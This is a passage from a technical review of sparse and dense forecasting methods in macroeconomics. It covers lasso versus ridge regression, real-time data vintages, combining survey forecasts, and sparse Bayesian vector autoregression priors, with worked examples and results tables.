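The lasso and ridge regression were almost equally accurate for the current quarter, but the lasso was less accurate at longer horizons. For the next quarter, its mean absolute error was 26 per cent above the autoregression's, while ridge regression's was 3 per cent below. This fits the theory of weak signals. At the end of a quarter, many monthly series already measure parts of that quarter's GDP, so the signals are strong. The predictors contain much less information about later quarters, and the lasso then keeps some that are only noise.

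The boosted model had the lowest squared error. It adds one common factor and its past values at a time, so it selects among factors rather than individual series. The lasso's average absolute error over the five quarters fell from 1.17 to 0.93 when it had only factors to choose from. A forecaster can therefore combine selection with a dense summary of the data, as in the hybrid method of Jokubaitis and colleagues.

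Karagiannakis suggests that the sparse-group lasso did poorly because sparse models do not capture the relationship between GDP and its predictors. The plain lasso is also sparse, but it matched ridge regression for the current quarter, which doesn't support this explanation. Other differences could explain the result. The sparse-group lasso used the smooth curves, which did worse than simple quarterly averages for many other methods in the same test, and it chose its penalty by cross-validation, while the plain lasso used the Bayesian information criterion.

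A few quarters dominate the squared errors. The autoregression's root mean squared error for the current quarter was 2.08 percentage points, about 2.8 times its mean absolute error of 0.74. If the errors were normally distributed, the ratio would be about 1.25. The pandemic quarters strongly influence every squared-error ranking in this study, so absolute errors are a useful check. By absolute error, the lasso and ridge regression remain just as close to each other for the current quarter, but the factor model falls from a clear lead to slightly behind both.

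### When true vintages replace revised data

None of these studies shows how data revisions affect a ranking. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, tested this by running the same forecasts twice. One run used the data available in each month, from the FRED-MD vintages for the United States and the European Central Bank's vintages for the euro area. The other used the final vintage, cut off at the same month. Both runs forecast inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate one, three and twelve months ahead, and the paper scored them against the final figures.

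The twelve models were vector autoregressions with three, six or eleven variables, constant or time-varying coefficients, and either no common factors or five. Pfarrhofer ranked them by cumulative log predictive score and compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of the 66 pairs of models that the rankings order alike minus the share that they order differently. It equals one if the rankings are identical, zero if they agree on half the pairs, and minus one if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

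| Horizon | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Close to one, with dips between the 2001 and 2008 recessions and during the second | Around zero for long stretches, and negative at times |
| Three months | Close to one after 2010, but near zero during and just after the 2008 recession | Mostly positive at first, negative after the debt crisis |
| Twelve months | Close to one, with differences mainly between the two recessions | Close to one except for a brief early period |

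In the euro area, the small model with constant coefficients and no factors ranked first for one-month forecasts on revised data, but second to last on the data available at the time.

The US result in the table is less reassuring than it looks, because it combines three variables and is based on forecasts of whole distributions. For single-number forecasts one month ahead, the two rankings were almost unrelated for all three variables until the 2008 recession. Cumulative scores are also noisy early in a test, when they cover few months, and models with similar accuracy can swap places by chance.

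Forecasts one and three months ahead were less accurate on true vintages than on final data for every model in both economies. At one month in the United States, medium and large models with changing coefficients lost the least accuracy. Pfarrhofer's comparison doesn't separate the effect of revisions from that of missing months, because the vintages differ from the final data in both respects. European agencies publish later and less regularly, so missing months may account for much of the difference between the two economies.

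All twelve models used the same shrinkage prior, which pulls small coefficients strongly towards zero but sets none exactly to zero. The study therefore shows that vintages can change a ranking, but not whether they change the ranking of the lasso against ridge regression. The four tests reproduce different parts of a forecaster's situation:

| Study | Late publication | Revisions to predictors | Figure used for scoring |
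|---|---|---|---|
| Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn | No | No | Revised GDP |
| Babii and colleagues | Yes | Outside its definition of a vintage | First GDP estimate |
| Karagiannakis | Yes | No | GDP as of April 2021 |
| Pfarrhofer | Yes | Yes | Final vintage |

### Do revisions hurt sparse models more?

The best-known results on sparsity in macroeconomics come from revised data. They include De Mol and colleagues' finding that lasso and factor forecasts are similar, the forecast test of Giannone and colleagues, and the comparisons by Smeekes and Wijler and by Chi and colleagues. The estimate that about 30 of 130 series help to predict industrial production also comes from revised data. First-published figures might give a different number. Heavily revised series might drop out because their early values are unreliable, or more series might enter because averaging them cancels the errors.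 Revisions affect results for share returns much less, because market prices are not revised.

There is a simple reason to expect sparse models to suffer more. Suppose a forecast is the average of $k$ predictors, and the first published value of each differs from its revised value by an error with variance $\omega^2$. If every pair of these errors has a correlation of $\rho$, and they are unrelated to the rest of the forecast error, they add

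$$\omega^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

to the mean squared forecast error. With independent errors, a model with five predictors adds $0.20\,\omega^2$ and one with 100 adds $0.01\,\omega^2$. Correlated errors reduce the dense model's advantage. At a correlation of 0.5, the figures are $0.60\,\omega^2$ and $0.505\,\omega^2$, so the gap is half as large. Revisions to employment in different industries, for instance, may well move together, because they rest on the same survey.

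Variable selection could make this worse. In the data available at any given date, most of the history has already been revised several times, and only the last few months are first estimates. A lasso fitted to these data selects series that predict well after revision, then forecasts from values that have not yet been revised. Ridge regression is fitted to the same history but relies less on any one series.

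The opposite effect is also possible, because a sparse model can avoid the problem by selecting series that agencies hardly revise. Interest rates changed very little between vintages in Pfarrhofer's data, and surveys come out early. In Smeekes and Wijler's test, the price series that the lasso selected most often was an index from a survey of manufacturers. A dense model always gives some weight to late and heavily revised series. Sparse models would gain most if the forecaster trained them only on first-published values, so that the selection accounted for how unreliable each series is.

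None of these four studies measures the size of either effect. Pfarrhofer's design would measure the two combined if it included both lasso and ridge forecasts for the same months, each made once with true vintages and once with the final data cut off at the same date. The change in the accuracy gap between lasso and ridge would be the effect of real-time data on sparse models. A third run, on the final data without the figures that were unpublished at the time, would separate the effect of revisions from that of missing figures. The FRED-MD vintages would allow this for US industrial production.

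## Using the lasso to combine survey forecasts

A lasso can choose among professional forecasters by using their forecasts as predictors. Nobody revises a forecast after submitting it, so these predictors avoid the problem of data revisions, although the outcomes are still revised. The benchmark is the simple average of all the forecasts, which economists have found hard to beat for decades. In forecasts of euro-area growth, a modified lasso's error was 7 to 8 per cent smaller than the average's when the penalty was chosen in hindsight, and 1 to 3 per cent smaller when it was chosen in advance.

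### Why the simple average is hard to beat

Suppose that forecasters A and B make unbiased, unrelated errors. A's errors have a variance of 1, and B's typical error is 25 per cent larger, so the variance is 1.56. The weight on A that minimises the squared error of the combined forecast is

$$\omega^* = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2} = 0.61$$

In practice the variances are unknown, so a forecaster has to estimate this weight from past errors. If the errors are normal and independent over time, estimating it from $T$ quarters multiplies the expected squared error by $1+1/(T-2)$. With 20 quarters, the results are:

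| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| A alone | 1.000 |
| B alone | 1.563 |
| Best weights, if known | 0.610 |
| Equal weights | 0.641 |
| Estimated weights | 0.644 |

Equal weights are slightly better than estimated ones here, even though A is clearly the better forecaster. Estimated weights need at least 22 quarters to outperform equal weights.

Real forecasters also share errors, for example when they all miss a recession. If both forecasts share an additional error with a variance of 2, even the best weights beat equal weights by only 1.2 per cent, and estimated weights do 4.3 per cent worse. Adding forecasters makes the weights harder to estimate. With ten forecasters and 20 quarters, estimating them raises the expected squared error 90 per cent above that of the best weights.

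### Dropping some forecasters and averaging the rest

The ordinary lasso pulls weights towards zero, which would push a combined growth forecast towards zero growth. Diebold and Shin (2019), in *Machine learning for regularized survey forecast combination*, proposed the partially egalitarian lasso, which drops some forecasters and pulls the remaining weights towards equality:

$$\min_\beta \sum_t\Big(y_t-\sum_i\beta_i f_{it}\Big)^2+\lambda_1\sum_i|\beta_i|+\lambda_2\sum_i\Big|\beta_i-\frac{1}{p(\beta)}\Big|$$

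Here $f_{it}$ is forecaster $i$'s forecast and $p(\beta)$ is the number of non-zero weights. This function jumps whenever a weight reaches zero, which makes it hard to minimise, so they used two steps. An ordinary lasso first selects $k$ forecasters, and a second regression then shrinks their weights towards $1/k$.

In the working-paper version, Diebold and Shin (2018) ran the test on forecasts of annual euro-area GDP growth from the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Because GDP figures appear late, these "one-year-ahead" forecasts look only six to eight months ahead. Diebold and Shin kept the 23 most frequent respondents and filled in missing answers. They estimated the weights on the latest 20 quarters, or fewer at the start, so they had more forecasters than quarters and could not use ordinary least squares. They tested the combined forecasts on the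 65 quarters from late 2000 to 2016.

They tried 200 penalty strengths and reported the one that turned out best over the test period:

| Method | Root mean squared error | Forecasters kept on average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.50 | 23 |
| Ridge regression | 1.51 | 23 |
| Lasso | 1.52 | 2.7 |
| Ridge regression or lasso, shrinking towards equal weights | 1.50 | 23 |
| Partially egalitarian lasso | 1.40 | 3.0 |
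| Best individual forecaster, in hindsight | 1.40 | 1 |

Shrinking all 23 weights towards equality did not improve on the simple average, because the best penalty was so strong that it made the weights equal. Equal weights were also best among the selected forecasters, so the whole gain came from selection. That gain was not statistically significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.15.

The selected group also changed over time. Even the forecaster chosen most often was in the group for only 32 of the 65 quarters, and the two least accurate forecasters were sometimes selected.

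### Choosing the penalty in advance

An earlier version of the study, Diebold and Shin (2017), in *Beating the Simple Average*, also chose the penalty in advance. It used 25 forecasters and a test period from 2000 to early 2014. At each date, the economists chose the penalty by cross-validation within the 20-quarter window. They held back one quarter at a time, and in a second run they also left out the quarters on either side of it. The root mean squared errors were:

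| Method | Penalty chosen in hindsight | Cross-validation | Cross-validation with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.612 | 1.612 | 1.612 |
| Ridge regression | 1.629 | 1.518 | 1.635 |
| Lasso | 1.596 | 2.090 | 2.074 |
| Ridge regression towards equal weights | 1.612 | 1.801 | 1.763 |
| Lasso selection, then simple average | 1.482 | 1.562 | 1.599 |
| Lasso selection, then ridge regression towards equal weights | 1.482 | 2.065 | 2.115 |

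Selecting forecasters with the lasso and then taking a simple average of their forecasts gave a gain of 3 per cent, or 1 per cent with the gap, compared with 8 per cent in hindsight. The versions that also estimated weights for the selected forecasters did much worse than the simple average. Cross-validation often chose too weak a penalty, so the plain lasso kept about 12 forecasters instead of three.

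Ridge regression did better with cross-validation, which could change the penalty each quarter, than with the single penalty chosen in hindsight for the whole period. This advantage disappeared when cross-validation left a gap around the held-out data. Annual growth rates in neighbouring quarters share three of their four quarters, so the run without the gap probably overstated ridge regression's accuracy when choosing the penalty. Removing all the overlap would take a gap of three quarters on each side, which is a lot to lose from a window of 20.

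The gain from selection existed in the test data, but a forecaster could have captured little of it beforehand, as with the hindsight model in the six-dataset study by Giannone and colleagues.

### The best-average rule

Since the best penalty in hindsight amounted to averaging a few forecasters, Diebold and Shin proposed doing this directly. Each quarter, their rule computes the past accuracy of every possible average of up to six forecasters and uses the most accurate one. With 23 forecasters, it compares 145,498 averages. The rule requires a maximum group size and a window length, but no penalty.

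With a 20-quarter window, the lasso combination had an error of 1.44, compared with 1.50 for the simple average, and it picked fewer than two forecasters on average. Averaging the three or four individually most accurate forecasters gave an error of 1.41. A two-quarter window had the lowest error, 1.36, with a p-value of 0.07. A version that also selected the window length, up to 40 quarters, had an error of 1.38.

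The results for short windows are doubtful. In the survey for the first quarter of 2007, for example, respondents forecast growth over the year to the third quarter of 2007, and the latest GDP figure they had was for the third quarter of 2006. Judging by the dates of the test, the rule chose its forecasters for that target using outcomes up to the second quarter of 2007, including three that were not yet available. A two-quarter window would contain only unavailable figures, and the version that chose its own window used about two quarters on average.

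### A test on later data

Shin later tested the rules on data that did not exist when the two economists designed them. In the table from Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, the errors are relative to those of the simple average, so a number below one is an improvement:

| Rule | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso selection then average, best penalty for 2000–2016 | 0.930 | 1.065 | 1.214 |
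| The same, with the best penalty for each period | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
| The same, with a cross-validated penalty | 0.964 | 1.027 | 1.134 |
| Best average of up to six | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Best average of up to six, choosing its own window | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
| Best individual forecaster of 2000–2016 | 0.933 | 1.005 | 1.040 |

The penalty that cut the error by 7 per cent in the original sample raised it by 6.5 per cent in the later period, and by 21 per cent with 2020 excluded. Even a new penalty chosen in hindsight barely beat the simple average over the whole later period, so selection could have reduced the error only slightly.

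The best-average rule with the 20-quarter window did better, with an error 2.6 per cent below the simple average's. The p-value for this gain was 0.24, and the four quarters of 2020 account for about 87 per cent of the simple average's total squared error. The rule's gain in the original period, 2000 to 2016, fell from 4.6 to 0.6 per cent when Shin rebuilt the data from current sources, using a newer GDP vintage and filling in missing answers differently. The gain in the later period did not change.

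Shin mainly wanted to see whether an AI coding agent could find a better way to choose the penalty. In three runs totalling 661 attempts, the agent found rules that cut the error for 2000 to 2016 by 14, 49 and 19 per cent. On the later data, two of them still beat the simple average, by 5.5 and 19 per cent, and the third did 9 per cent worse. The most successful rule averaged a few forecasters and then subtracted 80 per cent of its latest error. Without that correction, its gain on the later data was only 1 per cent, so selecting forecasters contributed little. The correction also used the outcome for the quarter just before the target, which a forecaster would not have had when the survey came out.

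Su (2021), in *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees*, averaged the forecasts of several committees, each formed by shrinking the forecasters' weights towards equality. The resulting forecast beat the simple average on the European survey during the COVID-19 recession, but that is only one episode.

### Combining probability forecasts

The European survey also asks forecasters for the probability that inflation will be in each of several ranges. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, combined these density forecasts into a weighted mixture. The weights in a mixture have to be non-negative and add up to one, or the result might not be a valid probability distribution. These constraints fix the sum of the absolute weights at one, so they work like a lasso with a preset penalty and usually set many weights to zero.

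They used 18 forecasters and added an artificial one that always gave a uniform distribution. The weights maximised the log predictive score over a rolling 20-quarter window, and the test covered 75 quarters from 2001 to 2019. Two versions added a penalty that pulled the weights towards equality, with its strength chosen in hindsight:

| Combination | Average log score | Forecasters kept on average |
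|---|---|---|
| Simple average | −1.98 | 18 |
| Weights adding up to one | −1.88 | 3.5 |
| The same with a ridge penalty | −1.86 | 5.0 |
| The same with an entropy penalty | −1.87 | 19 |
| Best average of four | −1.87 | 4 |
| Best individual forecaster, in hindsight | −2.02 | 1 |

The mixtures gave the actual outcome about 10 per cent more probability than the simple average did. The version with no extra penalty needed no hindsight, so this is better evidence for selection than the results for GDP growth. But dropping forecasters was not essential, because the entropy penalty, which rules out weights of exactly zero, kept all 19 and did just as well. Its weights could still be very unequal, so this does not show that a nearly equal average would have been enough.

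The artificial forecaster, a uniform distribution that the simple average did not include, may explain part of the gain. From 2008, the mixtures mainly moved probability from the centre of the distribution to the tails, which corrected the forecasters' overconfidence. Adding a uniform distribution has the same effect.

The small number of forecasters kept is also weak evidence that only a few are useful. Diebold and colleagues simulated 20 forecasters over 20 quarters, once with all of them equally good and once with half receiving much noisier information. The table gives average log scores, with the number of forecasters kept in brackets:

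| Combination | All equally good | Half much noisier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | −1.15 (20) | −1.64 (20) |
| Weights adding up to one | −1.31 (5.3) | −1.29 (4.7) |
| The same with a ridge penalty chosen in hindsight | −1.15 (20) | −1.19 (8.7) |
| Best average of any size | −1.33 (3.7) | −1.33 (3.5) |

The best-average rule kept fewer than four forecasters both when all 20 were equally useful and when ten were clearly better than the rest. With so short a record, it mostly picks forecasters who have been lucky. Selection beat the simple average only when the forecasters differed greatly in quality, and even then a penalty that kept more of them did better.

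### When forecasters come and go

All these tests concentrate on regular respondents and fill in their missing forecasts, but the survey has had more than 130 participants, many of whom answer only occasionally. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) develops a Bayesian method for this situation. It models inflation as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the forecasters' views, with weights that change over time. If a forecaster does not respond, the model infers the missing view from the others.

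Suppose three forecasters each have a weight of one third, and their views have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.5. If one does not respond, each of the other two takes over a third of the missing weight, and the remaining third moves to the intercept. With a correlation of 0.99, which Johnson and colleagues used for their main results, each takes over almost half. The combined forecast is then nearly the same as an average of the two who responded.

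The study used the 16 most frequent respondents, left their missing forecasts unfilled, and tested one-year-ahead inflation forecasts over 57 quarters from 2010. The method's root mean squared error was 7 to 8 per cent below that of equal weights, and its total log score was about 32 to 33 points higher. Filling each gap with the forecaster's last answer did worse than equal weights on both measures. Weighting forecasters by past accuracy did 13 per cent worse than equal weights in squared-error terms in the main table, but about the same in the supplement.

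The method does not select forecasters, so selection cannot explain the gain. Most of the gain came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, when the model shifted weight from the forecasters to its intercept. A simple average corrected for recent errors might have achieved some of this improvement, but the study did not include one.

The results also depend on the assumed correlation. With a correlation of zero, the inflation forecasts had errors 13 to 16 per cent larger than those of equal weights. For unemployment, the same setting gave the best results, with errors 30 to 38 per cent smaller, while a correlation of 0.99 gave errors between 5 per cent smaller and 7 per cent larger. A forecaster would have had to choose the correlation in advance, and the best choice differed between the two variables.

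## One-step-ahead density forecasts

Sparse methods have a mixed record at forecasting whole distributions. In US vector autoregressions, setting small coefficients to zero raised the log predictive score mainly in calm periods, by narrowing the forecast distributions, and lowered it in recessions. The highest scores often came from combining sparsity with prior knowledge, for example that a series' own past predicts it better than other series' pasts do.

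### From a lasso fit to a distribution

A lasso regression forecasts a single number, so the forecaster has to work out the spread around it. The simplest method has three steps:

1. Fit the lasso and compute the forecast $x_T'\hat\beta$.
2. Estimate the error variance by dividing the sum of squared residuals by $n-k-1$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ the number of predictors that the lasso kept.
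3. Use a bell curve with that mean and variance.

This plug-in density treats the estimated coefficients as the true ones. A common refinement re-estimates the selected coefficients by least squares and widens the density to allow for their standard errors, but it still treats the selected predictors as known in advance. Giannone and colleagues used both types of approximation for their log scores.

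In fact the list comes from a search through the same data. Suppose that none of 130 uncorrelated predictors has any effect, that the noise has a variance of one, and that a lasso on 240 months keeps five predictors on average. They are the five that happen to match the noise best. Together they appear to explain about 13 per cent of the variance, while five predictors chosen beforehand would appear to explain 2 per cent. The consequences for the density are:

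| Method | Variance that the density assumes | Variance of the actual forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso, plug-in density | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Lasso selection, then least squares with standard errors | 0.91 | 1.13 |

The refitted model underestimates the noise because its false effects fit part of it, and those same effects add error to the next forecast. Its 95 per cent interval would therefore contain the outcome in about 92 per cent of months. The plain lasso does much better here because it shrinks the five coefficients almost to zero.

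Another weakness of the plain lasso's plug-in density is that its width is the same every month. An error in a coefficient affects the forecast more when the predictor is far from its average, so a density that allowed for such errors would widen in a slump.

Several methods allow for uncertainty about the predictors or avoid the bell curve:

- The bootstrap draws many artificial samples from the data, refits the lasso on each and adds a random residual to each forecast. The spread then reflects changes in the list of predictors, but the artificial samples repeat the noise of the original one, so a predictor that the lasso first chose by luck tends to come up again.
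- The Bayesian lasso draws coefficients from the posterior instead of taking only the most probable ones, but its single overall penalty shrinks large coefficients along with small ones.
- The horseshoe prior gives each coefficient its own degree of shrinkage as well as a common one. It can shrink most coefficients almost to zero and leave a few large ones nearly unchanged.
- A spike-and-slab prior averages the density over many lists of predictors, but in large models the simulation may cover only a small part of the possible lists.
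- Quantile regression estimates the 5 per cent quantile, the median and so on directly, with or without a penalty. The forecaster can then fit a smooth curve to the quantiles. *Words Matter*, a 2025 study of the risk of weak GDP growth, uses a skewed Student-t distribution for this.

### Priors for large vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression with 21 series and four lags has 84 lag coefficients and a constant in each equation, or 1,785 coefficients in total. Economists estimate such models on about 240 quarters of data, so the forecasts depend heavily on the prior.

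The standard choice is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman described in 1986. It is a dense prior, meaning that it sets no coefficient to zero. It shrinks the coefficients on other series more than those on a series' own past, and those on distant lags more than those on recent ones. In the version Gruber and Kastner used, for two series measured on the same scale, the prior standard deviation at the first lag is 0.4 for a series' own past and 0.06 for the other series. At the fourth lag, these fall to 0.1 and 0.016.

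The horseshoe, Dirichlet-Laplace and normal-gamma are newer priors, not designed for economic data, that combine an overall degree of shrinkage with a separate adjustment for each coefficient. Cross, Hou and Poon (2020), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with large Bayesian VARs*, compared them with two established priors, a Minnesota prior with an estimated degree of shrinkage and a form of spike-and-slab prior. They found that the newer priors did not systematically improve point or density forecasts in either small or large datasets. They suggest that macroeconomic data may be dense rather than sparse.

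Gruber and Kastner ran a similar contest with 21 quarterly US series on revised data up to the first quarter of 2020. They allowed the variance of the errors to change over time and scored the joint density of all 21 series one quarter ahead. The table gives total log scores relative to the Minnesota prior with fixed settings and four lags:

| Prior | Two lags | Three lags | Four lags |
|---|---|---|---|
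| Minnesota, fixed | −18.8 | −8.0 | 0 |
| Minnesota, shrinkage estimated from the data | 7.7 | 9.9 | 18.5 |
| Dirichlet-Laplace | 10.9 | 24.5 | 2.7 |
| Horseshoe | −18.8 | −7.1 | −39.4 |
| Horseshoe with grouped coefficients | 23.6 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Spike-and-slab | −29.2 | −38.9 | −55.4 |

The ordinary horseshoe did worse than the estimated Minnesota prior at every lag length. This agrees with Cross and colleagues, although they placed their priors on transformed coefficients, which makes the two studies hard to compare directly.

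The horseshoe prior did best once Gruber and Kastner let the overall shrinkage differ between a series' own lags and those of other series, and from one lag to the next. The Minnesota prior makes the same distinctions. The best model is therefore sparse in the coefficients on other series, but much of its lead comes from knowledge that economists already had.

The lead of 54 log points is also small per quarter. It averages between 0.34 and 0.45 log points for the 21 series jointly, or about 0.02 for each series. The average is a range because the paper gives two start dates for the forecasts, 1980 and 1990.

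The spike-and-slab prior's poor score is not evidence against sparsity itself. The slab's standard deviation was 100 times that of the coefficient's estimate under a flat prior, so the model hardly shrank the coefficients it kept. Selection without shrinkage also forecast poorly in the theory and simulations on best-subset selection.

The treatment of the errors mattered at least as much as the treatment of the coefficients. A joint density forecast has to include the correlations between the errors of different series, because the series can move together unexpectedly within a quarter. The model has 210 such relationships, and the main analysis used a horseshoe prior for them. When Gruber and Kastner replaced this with a nearly flat prior, the total score of the best model fell from 54 to −17, and that of the model with an estimated Minnesota prior and four lags fell from 18 to −50. Both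 drops are larger than the gap between the two models. A prior that shrank all 210 relationships equally did worse still, apparently because a few of them are strong.

Simulations suggest why the grouped horseshoe is a fairly safe choice. With 100 observations and a sparse true model, its error in estimating the coefficients was 2.52, against 4.71 for the estimated Minnesota prior. With a dense true model, the Minnesota prior's error was only slightly lower, at 2.54 against 2.65.

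### Winners that change over time

In Gruber and Kastner's results, the estimated Minnesota prior was very competitive before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and only the grouped horseshoe matched it among the sparse priors. After the crisis, the sparse priors with grouped coefficients gained much more.

A forecaster could not have known in 2005 that this would happen, so the two economists also tried dynamic model averaging. The method combines the density forecasts of all the models and updates the weight of each model $i$ every quarter:

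$$w_{i,t} \propto w_{i,t-1}^{0.99}\; p_i(y_t)$$

Here $p_i(y_t)$ is the density that model $i$ gave to the outcome. The exponent gradually reduces the weight of older scores, so a score from 69 quarters ago counts half as much as the latest one. If two models start with equal weights, a lead of one log point gives the better model a weight of 73 per cent, and a lead of five points gives it more than 99 per cent.

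The average was therefore often close to a single model. Until the end of the 2000s, the largest weight alternated between the Minnesota prior and the grouped horseshoe. From 2010 to 2015 another sparse prior had almost all the weight, and at the end it shared the weight equally with the horseshoe. The average was almost never worse than any single model. When Gruber and Kastner scored only GDP, consumer prices and the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the weights were more spread out, and a Dirichlet-Laplace prior that had received almost no weight before had the largest weight after 2010.

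### Setting small coefficients to zero after estimation

Ex-post sparsification takes a different route. The researcher first estimates a dense model with a shrinkage prior and then sets the small coefficients to zero. Huber, Koop and Onorante (2019), in *Inducing sparsity and shrinkage in time-varying parameter models*, apply this to every draw from the posterior rather than to the average coefficients. For a draw $b$, they look for a sparse vector $\gamma$ that gives nearly the same fitted values:

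$$\min_\gamma\ \tfrac12\lVert Xb - X\gamma\rVert^2 + \sum_j \frac{|\gamma_j|}{b_j^2}$$

This is a lasso problem in which small coefficients face a much larger penalty than big ones. One pass through the predictors, adjusting each in turn, gives a simple thresholding rule, which the statisticians Ray and Bhattacharya proposed:

$$\gamma_j = \text{sign}(b_j)\,\max\left(|b_j| - \frac{1}{b_j^2\,\lVert X_j\rVert^2},\ 0\right)$$

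where $\lVert X_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of squares of predictor $j$. With 200 observations and a predictor whose variance is one, that sum is 200, and the rule changes four draws as follows:

| Draw | After thresholding |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1.00 | 0.995 |

Unlike the lasso, the rule leaves large coefficients almost unchanged. It sets a draw to zero if its absolute value is below $200^{-1/3}$, or 0.17, which is 2.4 standard errors if the noise also has a variance of one. The rule has no tuning parameter, but it ignores the variance of the noise, so the result depends on the units of the target. Recording 2 per cent growth as 0.02 instead of 2 makes every coefficient a hundred times smaller but does not change the threshold, so the rule would set nearly all of them to zero.

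The researcher then makes a forecast from each thinned draw and pools the forecasts into a density. A predictor can be present in some draws and absent from others, so the density still reflects uncertainty about which predictors belong in the model, much as Bayesian model averaging does. In the largest model of Huber and colleagues, only one lag coefficient in the equations for the three target variables was kept in every draw, the one linking the policy rate to the previous quarter's one-year Treasury rate, but many others were kept in some draws.

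The expected gain comes from the variance of the forecast. Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante (2021), in *Combining shrinkage and sparsity in conjugate vector autoregressive models*, explain this with the formula for a vector autoregression with constant error variance. For one variable it reads

$$\text{Var}(y_{T+1}) = \sigma^2\Big(1+\sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j v_{ij}\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the shocks, $x_i$ the latest value of predictor $i$, and $v_{ij}$ the uncertainty about the coefficients relative to $\sigma^2$. Suppose that each coefficient has a $v_{ii}$ of 0.0005, that the coefficient errors are unrelated, and that every predictor is one standard deviation from its mean. A model with three series and five lags has 15 lag coefficients in each equation, which add less than 1 per cent to the variance. With 165 series the 825 lag coefficients add 41 per cent, even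 though each is quite precisely estimated on its own. Setting a coefficient to zero in every draw removes its contribution.

The same formula suggests a drawback of sparse models, which is that with few coefficients their forecast densities do not widen when large errors are likely. In a slump, every predictor might be two standard deviations from its mean, and the dense model's 825 coefficients would then add 165 per cent to the variance.

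### Gains in the mean and in the variance

Huber and colleagues tested the rule on quarterly US data up to 2017, with coefficients and error variances that change over time. Their benchmark was a vector autoregression with constant coefficients and the Dirichlet-Laplace prior. The table shows their results one quarter ahead for the horseshoe prior. Each cell gives the relative RMSE, where lower is better, and then the average gain in log score per quarter:

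| Target | 3 series, dense | 3 series, sparsified | 20 series, dense | 20 series, sparsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.52; 0.20 | 0.53; 0.22 | 0.82; 0.00 | 0.53; 0.21 |
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | 0.86; 0.12 | 0.90; 0.09 | 1.03; 0.03 | 0.94; 0.01 |
| Policy rate | 0.83; 0.55 | 0.82; 0.60 | 1.06; 0.23 | 0.89; 0.56 |

Sparsification cut the squared error of the large model's GDP forecasts by 58 per cent. But the dense model with three series was just as good for GDP and the policy rate, and better for inflation. In this test, sparsification mostly reduced the error caused by having too many coefficients, and the 17 extra series gave no advantage over the small model.

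Until the 2008–09 recession, the point forecasts of the sparsified and dense models were almost equally accurate, so the sparsified models' gain in log score during expansions came from narrower distributions. In the recession, the sparsified models with 8 and 20 series made somewhat smaller point errors than the dense ones, but their log scores fell behind. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a variance that was too small for such large shocks. The survey mixtures, by contrast, gained after 2008 by moving probability into the tails.

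Hauzenberger and colleagues applied the rule to much larger models with constant coefficients and constant error variances. They also thinned out the relationships between the errors of different equations. Their version never drops a series' own first lag, penalises more distant lags more heavily, and multiplies the whole penalty by a number $\lambda$. The test covers 1990 to 2018, and the benchmark is a dense Minnesota model with three series. The table gives total log scores one quarter ahead, relative to that benchmark:

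| Model | All three targets jointly | GDP growth | Consumer price inflation | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 series, $\lambda=0.1$ | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| 21 series, dense | 20.0 | 17.4 | −2.3 | 6.8 |
| 21 series, $\lambda=0.1$ | 30.0 | 19.2 | −6.6 | 18.9 |
| 21 series, $\lambda=1$ | 10.9 | 6.6 | −15.5 | 19.3 |
| 165 series, dense | 6.3 | 11.7 | −8.1 | 7.0 |
| 165 series, $\lambda=0.1$ | −8.8 | 4.5 | −33.1 | 22.5 |

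The best model has 21 series and a mild penalty. It beats the dense version by 10 log points over 116 quarters, and almost all of the gain comes from the policy rate. With $\lambda = 1$, the default that Ray and Bhattacharya recommended, the joint score is well below the dense model's. A forecaster in 1990 would have had to guess the right penalty. (The rows for 165 series use the middle of three prior settings.)

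For GDP, hardly any of the gain comes from the mean forecast. Mildly sparsifying the dense 21-series model lowered the relative RMSE only from 0.844 to 0.837. For the policy rate, the mean forecast improved too, with the RMSE falling from 1.216 to 0.817. In the paper's preprint, Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante (2020) suggest that much of the improvement reflects the years when the policy rate was stuck near zero. A model with most coefficients at zero predicts a rate close to zero with little uncertainty, which was right for about seven years but might not be in another period.

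The inflation forecasts show that an overly narrow density can hurt the log score while barely affecting point errors. In the model with 165 series, the mild penalty raised the RMSE by 3.5 per cent but lowered the log score by 25 points. Hauzenberger and colleagues explain that too large a penalty reduces the variance so much that outliers get hardly any probability.

The financial crisis had a similar effect on the joint scores. Sparsification often helped up to 2008, but the large sparsified model lost much of its lead during the crisis. The mid-sized sparsified model also lost a little ground to its dense version, then recovered and led at the end of the sample.

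The preprint's simulations confirm that the result depends on how many of the true coefficients are zero. With 30 series, 240 observations and $\lambda$ equal to one, sparsification cut the error in the coefficients by 56 per cent when nine in ten were zero, but raised it by 9 per cent when only one in ten was. Hauzenberger and colleagues point out that the dense case is hard for their method because the rule may wrongly remove its many small coefficients. The economic data in the earlier sections also seem to involve many small coefficients.

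### Density nowcasts of GDP with sparse groups

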